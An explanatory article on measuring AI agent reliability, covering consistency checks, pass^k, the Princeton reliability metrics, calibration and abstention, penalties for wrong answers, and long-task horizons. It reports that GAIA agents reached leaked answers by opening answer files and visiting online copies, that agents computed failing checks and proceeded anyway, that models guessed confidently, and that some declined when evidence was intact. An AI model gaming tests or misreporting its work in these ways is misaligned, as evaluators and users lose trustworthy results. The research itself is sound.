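*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such tests for systems that may be better at a task than the people judging them. The researchers found contradictions in three areas. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would improve and then get worse, although a record can only stand or improve. A language model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his criminal record. Each contradiction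 shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

Forecasts are hard to score because their outcomes aren't known yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much a trader could earn from a forecaster's contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election. A trader sells it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the first party wins and the other paying $1 if the second does. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins.

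Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to make more accurate forecasts. However, a forecaster can pass a consistency check and still make useless forecasts. For example, if it answers "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question, the chances it gives a question and its opposite will always add up to 100 per cent.

Gupta applied the rewording test to agents, using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A run succeeded if the database ended in the right state, such as the right passenger having a confirmed seat on the right flight, whatever steps the agent took. With the original instructions, agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 per cent of 160 runs. This fell to 88.1 per cent when Gupta paraphrased the instructions, added irrelevant details and included corrections partway through. Agents built on GPT-4o fell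 from 95.0 to 88.8 per cent. Both models are old and the 160 runs cover only 20 tasks, so the size of the drop may differ in other systems.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

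pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Pass@k is the relevant measure when a sound checker can pick out a success. Pass^k matters more when every output takes effect without review.

An agent can solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 and tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Over ten attempts at each task, the agent solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 per cent every time. Its results were therefore inconsistent on about 42 per cent of the tasks.

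Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimate is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one leaves out both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1 in 45, or 2.2 per cent. Yet an agent that really does succeed 80 per cent of the time has a 0.8⁸ chance of eight successes in a row, which is 16.8 per cent.

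The table shows how this happens for an agent whose true success rate is 80 per cent. The last column instead raises the observed success rate to the eighth power.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Standard estimate of pass^8 | Observed rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |

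Over many ten-run trials, the standard estimate averages 16.8 per cent, which is correct, but about six in ten trials give 2.2 per cent or zero. The simpler calculation varies less, but its average of about 29 per cent is too high.

Ten runs are too few for either method. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 44 and 97 per cent, which puts pass^8 between 0.2 and about 82 per cent. Certification requires far larger samples, as discussed in a later section.

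Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, interpret the 2.2 per cent as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support such a precise conclusion. In their own tests of a customer-support agent, pass^8 for checking refund eligibility ranged from 23 to 50 per cent, depending on the simulated customer's personality. Each personality had 16 runs, so the difference between those figures is a single run, 14 successes compared with 15.

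Users also bring different requests, but pass^k measures success on repeated attempts at the same one. Steady, the refund system from the first section, decides the same 60 of 100 requests correctly on every run, so its pass^8 is 60 per cent. But if eight customers each bring a request drawn at random, the chance that all eight get the right decision is only 1.7 per cent (0.6⁸).

### Why the same agent succeeds and fails

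The random choice of tokens is an obvious possible cause of differences between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using arithmetic that gives the same result at any batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent for one model and from 15.2 to 20.5 per cent for another, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent for the third. All three models still solved many tasks in some runs and not others. The computer an agent works on can also change slightly between runs, and a small difference early on can affect every later step.

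Unclear instructions explain some of the variation. For example, a request to save a chart may omit the location or file name. An agent that has to guess will only sometimes match what the marking program checks for. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria, using information from the marking program. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 67.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7 to 38.2 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5.

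In another test, a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt. With up to five retries, Kimi 2.5 solved 63.4 per cent of tasks in all three runs. This is not a fair comparison with a single attempt, and the simulated user knew more about the marking than a real user would. Still, the results suggest that an agent could become more consistent by asking questions when a request is ambiguous.

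### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined repetition and rewording with several other tests. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
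| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
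| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that people usually find easy, but that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The study used 165 of them. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer, and a program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one. The study used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because other researchers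 had found errors in the rest.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations that real users make. One question about Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". To test the effect of a changed environment, the researchers renamed data fields and altered formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might appear as 2:00 PM. They also made tool calls fail at random, mostly through timeouts, server errors and request limits.

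After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o looked for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is left out of this average, which could hide the disasters of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 per cent.

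### Scoring repeated outcomes

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its outcomes is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)².

Three successes in five give p = 0.6, and (1.2 − 1)² is 0.04.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
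|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The first version of the study used a different formula, given in Princeton's *Methodology*, an online guide to the metrics. That formula divided the sample variance by p(1 − p), the variance of the runs themselves, and subtracted the result from 1. Sample variance is slightly larger because it estimates the spread of all possible runs from a few. With five runs, it is exactly 1.25 times p(1 − p), so the score was −0.25 whenever the runs disagreed at all. The program then replaced the negative score with zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

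Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, and the final version corrects it. In an article about the first version, Rabanser and colleagues put outcome consistency at 30 to 75 per cent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website now lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Some of this change comes from new models and repairs to the tests, so it doesn't measure progress.

### What the study found

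Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy now ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

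Comparing the two trends requires some care, because a point of accuracy is not equivalent to a point on the reliability scale. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable, so accuracy and reliability tend to rise together. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it is not necessarily improving slowly. In the first version of the study, extending the trend in a straight line would have brought agents to perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

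Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. The tracker's scores are 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. The changing order matters if a company has to audit or undo what an agent did, even when the final result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

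Changes in wording affected agents more than broken tools did. Most agents scored close to 1 for faults and changes in environment, but their scores for wording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording lowered scores more on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to a small set of possible actions, such as changing a booking. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and the agent may never return to the right line of search.

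The high scores for faults probably reflect the test as much as the agents. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20 per cent chance of a fault, but according to their outline of the program, it then retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so about 2 per cent of calls would return a failure to the agent. They also say that their tests cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in use.

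Gupta found larger differences in a test that returned error messages directly to the agents. Agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that reflected on their failures before retrying recovered from 35 of 52. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that reflection makes an agent more robust.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Models also became better at estimating their overall success rate, but improved little at predicting which tasks they would fail, a problem discussed in the next section.

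### Leaked answers and faulty answer keys

While preparing the final version, Rabanser and colleagues found three ways in which agents could get hold of GAIA's answers:

- The file containing each question also contained its answer. The program gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored.
- The names of some folders included "GAIA", which told the agent that it was taking a known test.
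- Copies of the answers were available online, and many agents went straight to them.

The researchers removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the websites that commonly host it. Looking up answers can raise both accuracy and outcome consistency. The researchers also repaired faults that had made some tasks impossible. For example, agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because software was missing. Such a fault lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency, because an agent that fails the same task five times gets a consistency score of 1 on that task.

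Some of the answer keys in τ-bench were wrong, and some tasks were ambiguous. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

A faulty answer key can affect measures of consistency and confidence differently. If an agent solves a task every time but the key always marks it wrong, the agent still looks perfectly consistent. If it also reports 95 per cent confidence, it looks badly overconfident, although its confidence was justified. Removing the faulty tasks solves this problem but leaves a small sample. With 26 tasks, one task dropping from five successes to three lowers the average outcome score by almost 0.04.

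### Objections to the Princeton measures

Reliability needs a separate measure because two systems with the same imperfect score can fail in very different ways, as Steady and Shifting do. A system can also do well on a benchmark's own wording and much worse on a paraphrase. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right would not need the separate measure, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep introducing harder ones.

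The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than this reply suggests. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its average outcome score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². The score reaches that minimum when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. The minimum is zero at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.36 at 80 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. A very accurate agent therefore gets a high outcome score automatically, even if nobody can predict its few failures.

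Another objection is that variety is sometimes useful. A brainstorming tool would be poor if it produced the same ideas every time, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose or give it less weight.

A reviewer of the first version on PREreview, a website for public reviews of research papers, complained that the study gives users too little help in choosing those weights. The weights can change the ranking. If only robustness counted, the agent in seventh place on the tracker would come first, although it succeeds on only about half of its tasks. The reviewer also asked whether some of the metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same strength twice. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual metrics that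 matter for their purpose instead of relying on the overall score.

The reviewer was also concerned that the language model used to judge how harmful a mistake is may itself be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and plan to have people validate the safety scores.

Weak agents can also get high outcome scores, because a system that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7 per cent of tasks, yet its outcome score of 0.80 is higher than those of ten of the other fourteen agents. The researchers designed the score to measure repeatability separately from success, and they recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy. Pass^k avoids the problem by giving no credit for repeated failure, but a low pass^k can mean either that a system is inconsistent or that it can't do the task, so a user who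 wants to know both needs at least two numbers.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Majority voting, which means running a system several times and taking the most common answer, can make an inconsistent system steadier. Suppose a system has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and each run is independent. In five runs, it gives exactly three correct answers 34.6 per cent of the time, four 25.9 per cent and five 7.8 per cent, so the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If the system has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, so voting makes it less accurate.

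If a benchmark contains equal numbers of these two kinds of question, voting leaves accuracy at 50 per cent but raises outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.13. This happens because voting makes the system more likely to give the answer it already tends to give, whether or not that answer is right.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If the right answer appears in 40 per cent of runs and no two wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice. In five runs, this happens 66 per cent of the time. A question with a numerical answer may come close to this if the system's mistakes are scattered, but a common misunderstanding can produce the same wrong number repeatedly.

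Voting over five runs also takes five times as much computation, and it is hard to use with an agent that takes actions. An airline's agent, for example, can't issue the same refund in every run. Each run would need its own copy of the database, or the agent would have to propose its actions and carry them out only after the vote.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem, because a system can repeat the same mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a system gets 80 right every time, gets 10 wrong every time and answers the other 10 at random. Its accuracy averages 85 per cent. If a user accepts an answer only when five runs all agree, about 88.6 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. Requiring more runs to agree could not raise this above 88.9 per cent, because the user would still accept the 10 answers that are wrong every time. Different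 models may also agree on the same mistake, as those in Kohli's panel did, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that models often share training data.

In this example, disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the five runs differ, the question is one of the 10 that the system answers at random, and the majority is right only half the time, so the user should check the answer another way. A unanimous answer may also deserve a test, such as a reworded or related question, because repeating the same question will not expose a mistake that the system always makes.

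## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Disagreement between runs is one warning that an answer may be wrong. A system can also give a warning by attaching a confidence level to each answer or by declining to answer. Good warnings can make a less accurate system more useful than a more accurate one.

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems that answer customers' questions, and its staff have time to check 25 answers in every 100. The first system gets 90 right but gives no sign of which 10 are wrong. Staff who check 25 answers at random will find two or three mistakes, and the other seven or eight will reach customers. The second system gets only 80 right, but it marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 mistakes. If staff check the marked answers, only two mistakes reach customers. If the marks were random, about 15 would, so the benefit depends on how well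 the system picks out its own mistakes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

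Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the system's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

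The table compares three systems that each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 60% for the seven right answers, 50% for the three wrong ones | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 100% for five right answers, 40% for the other five (two right, three wrong) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

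The first system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust, because it is the same for all ten. The second system's confidence figures are badly wrong, but a user who accepted only answers above 55 per cent would get all seven right answers and no wrong ones. The third system is calibrated and also identifies five answers that need no checking.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer who knows how often the second system is right at each confidence level can replace 60 per cent with 100 and 50 per cent with 0. The first system gives all ten answers the same confidence, so changing that figure wouldn't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. This difference matters when interpreting the Princeton study, where the agents improved more in calibration than in discrimination.

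The Brier score also gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the system states a confidence c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c equals p.

None of these measures shows whether a system should have answered at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated zero confidence each time.

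### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. The model generates this figure the same way it generates other text, and the figure is usually too high. It may also have little relation to what the model does next. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, telling them to answer only when their chance of being right was above a given threshold. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that followed its stated confidence exactly would have shown a difference of 100 points.

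Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. These measure how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be true. A popular misconception can therefore have a high probability. A correct answer can also look doubtful because its probability is split between several wordings, such as "4 July" and "July 4th".

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by showing the model its answer in a new conversation, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the token for "true". They still need to recalibrate that probability on questions with known answers. Training can also distort token probabilities. In Moon's models, training on which of two responses people prefer raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points.

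A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. It works well when the model is inventing an answer. In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Agreement among a model's answers does not expose a mistake that the model repeats. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

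### Answering only some of the questions

In selective answering, a system with a usable measure of its confidence answers the questions where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Raising the confidence required to answer usually reduces the error rate, but it also reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

Suppose a well-calibrated system is given 1,000 questions. Its confidence is 95 per cent on 400 of them, 80 per cent on 200, 60 per cent on another 200 and 30 per cent on the remaining 200.

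| Answers only above | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (answers everything) | 100% | 720 | 280 | 28% |
| 50% | 80% | 660 | 140 | 17.5% |
| 75% | 60% | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| 90% | 40% | 380 | 20 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 per cent prevents 40 wrong answers but also withholds 160 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and what happens to the unanswered questions. If the system had given every question the same 72 per cent confidence, it would have been just as well calibrated, but any threshold would have made it answer either every question or none.

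Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that provides guarantees about how often the system will answer and how often its answers will be right. In their experiments, 75 per cent of the answers given were correct. These guarantees depend on a sample of questions with known answers, so they hold only while new questions resemble that sample. The researchers left the model unchanged, partly because retraining a model to decline questions it can't answer can make it decline too often.

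### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed that language models often guess instead of declining to answer because of how the models first learn and how developers grade them.

A model first learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text mentions them so often.

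Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave some but could still score it below a fair answer containing invented facts.

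Ranking systems by accuracy alone can mislead, as the 2026 version of the work shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

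### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L ÷ (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

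L = t ÷ (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. These penalties give the system with 1,000 questions the following total scores.

| Answers only above | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **720** | 440 | −120 | −1,800 |
| 50% | 660 | **520** | 240 | −600 |
| 75% | 540 | 480 | **360** | 0 |
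| 90% | 380 | 360 | 320 | **200** |

For each penalty, the best policy (in bold) is to answer only above the matching threshold. With no penalty, it is to answer everything.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They also propose that developers build penalties into the benchmarks they already use, because few people pay attention to separate tests for invented facts.

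An experiment tested the first proposal by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This method reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their scores under ordinary grading. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method (adapted to pick the better answer when there was no penalty) improved every model's score at every penalty. The experiment shows that stated penalties favour more cautious methods, but not that developers would train models differently if benchmarks changed.

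### Objections and early adoption

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that does well under stated rules may still guess in everyday use. Their scheme also treats all mistakes as equally bad and leaves out hedged replies such as "probably 1987".

A more serious problem is that models may not follow the rule. All four leading models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points their ordinary answers scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

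Moon found that the small open models hardly responded to the threshold. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the share by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Testing only one threshold could have made the effect of the instruction look like careful judgement.

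The models' poor knowledge of their own chances of being right does not fully explain this. Moon also told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. At 70 per cent, for example, they should have given the answer if the threshold was 50 per cent and declined if it was 90 per cent. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

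One solution is to have a separate program decide whether to answer, by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers. But the confidence must be well calibrated, and calibration may not carry over to new material. When Moon calibrated the program on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75 per cent threshold than giving the models the "I abstain" line.

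Some published scores now deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point per wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does much the same in its Omniscience Index, a test of factual knowledge. The index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. With a one-point penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever a system is more than 50 per cent confident, and that threshold is too low for questions about drug doses, for example.

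### Do newer models hold back more?

A few years ago, language models were becoming less likely to hold back from answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. They classed replies to five kinds of task, from addition to science questions, as correct, wrong or avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

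Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers. But they avoided far fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given no answer. People checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions. Users could not rely on the models for easy tasks either. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and still failed some very simple ones.

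This trend no longer holds for every model. GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 2.6 per cent for the older o4-mini. The Omniscience results also suggest that leading models now decline more often. Around April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent of questions answered correctly and an index of 20. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37 per cent of the questions incorrectly and declined about 6 per cent. In a later table, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68 per cent right and an index of 46, so it answered about 22 per cent incorrectly and declined about 10 per cent.

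Even so, when Claude Fable 5.1 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The comparison is also between models from two companies, so it can't isolate the effect of size or training. Declining is only useful in a model that can also answer some questions correctly, and a model can get a very low rate of wrong answers on this measure by declining almost everything. In an edition from about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate.

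Models can also misjudge when to decline to answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave people and models questions with three sources of evidence, such as pictures and sound, and corrupted some or all of the sources. When all three were corrupted, people declined to answer about 98 per cent of the time, but no model declined more than 82 per cent. When one source was intact, people almost never declined, but some models declined too often.

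### Stopping partway through a task

An agent also has to decide whether to continue when an early result shows that the next step would be invalid. In October 2026, Peng, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *DMAIC-Bench* with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving a factory process.

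Before studying why a product's dimensions vary, for example, an engineer checks the measuring gauge. If too much of the variation comes from the gauge itself, the measurements can't support the analysis, and the engineer should stop or collect better data. The researchers made matching versions of each decision, in which the agent reached the same point in the work but the data either passed or failed the check. An agent that always continued or always stopped would therefore be wrong in half of the versions.

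Across 13 models from six companies, agents chose correctly in 92 per cent of the matched decisions where they should have continued, but in only 19 per cent of those where they should have stopped or changed course. The best model chose correctly in 25 per cent of the decisions to stop or change course. Eighteen of the tasks required switching to a different analysis, and agents completed the correct route in only 6 of 234 attempts at these tasks.

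In 174 errors, the agent correctly calculated the failing result, reported it, and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out. Better confidence estimates would not prevent such errors, because the agent already had the evidence it needed and did not act on it.

The 19 per cent comes from a strict scoring rule that counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts in quality control therefore read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47 per cent of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 61 per cent. No people attempted the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

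The agents may have continued because they treated stopping as failure. When the instructions said that justified stopping counted as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's success at stopping or changing course rose from 23 to 79 per cent. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, which lowered its success at continuing from 82 to 67 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23 per cent, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50 per cent.

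In a follow-up on 32 tasks, Peng and colleagues instead stated the rules for when each analysis was valid. This raised the DeepSeek model's success at stopping or changing course by 25 percentage points, to 44 per cent, and hardly lowered its success at continuing when it should. The same instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's success at continuing by 42 percentage points.

Three OpenAI models did much better on a smaller set of genetics tasks whose instructions set out the required checks. They stopped in 62 of the 72 cases where they should have. The subject, the instructions and the position of the checks all differed from those in the industrial tasks, so it is unclear why the models did better. In nine of the ten errors, the agent had already correctly calculated a result that should have made it stop.

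## What happens to reliability on long tasks?

An agent that continues after a failed check can spoil all its later work, and it has more chances to make this mistake on a longer task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the result. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
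|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do a task ten times as long equally well, the agent has to make a tenth as many errors per step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real errors often cluster. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2 per cent of the steps wrong on the other half. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average, but it now completes 57 per cent of 100-step tasks. Recovery helps even more. A coding agent that sees an error message can fix the line that caused it. If it repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm, it completes about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks.

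An error the agent does not repair can also make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened to models that answered without reasoning first. Alibaba's Qwen3, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer, was about as accurate at the hundredth turn as it had been earlier.

### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks don't divide naturally into steps. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

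A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

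The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human professionals. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The professionals are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

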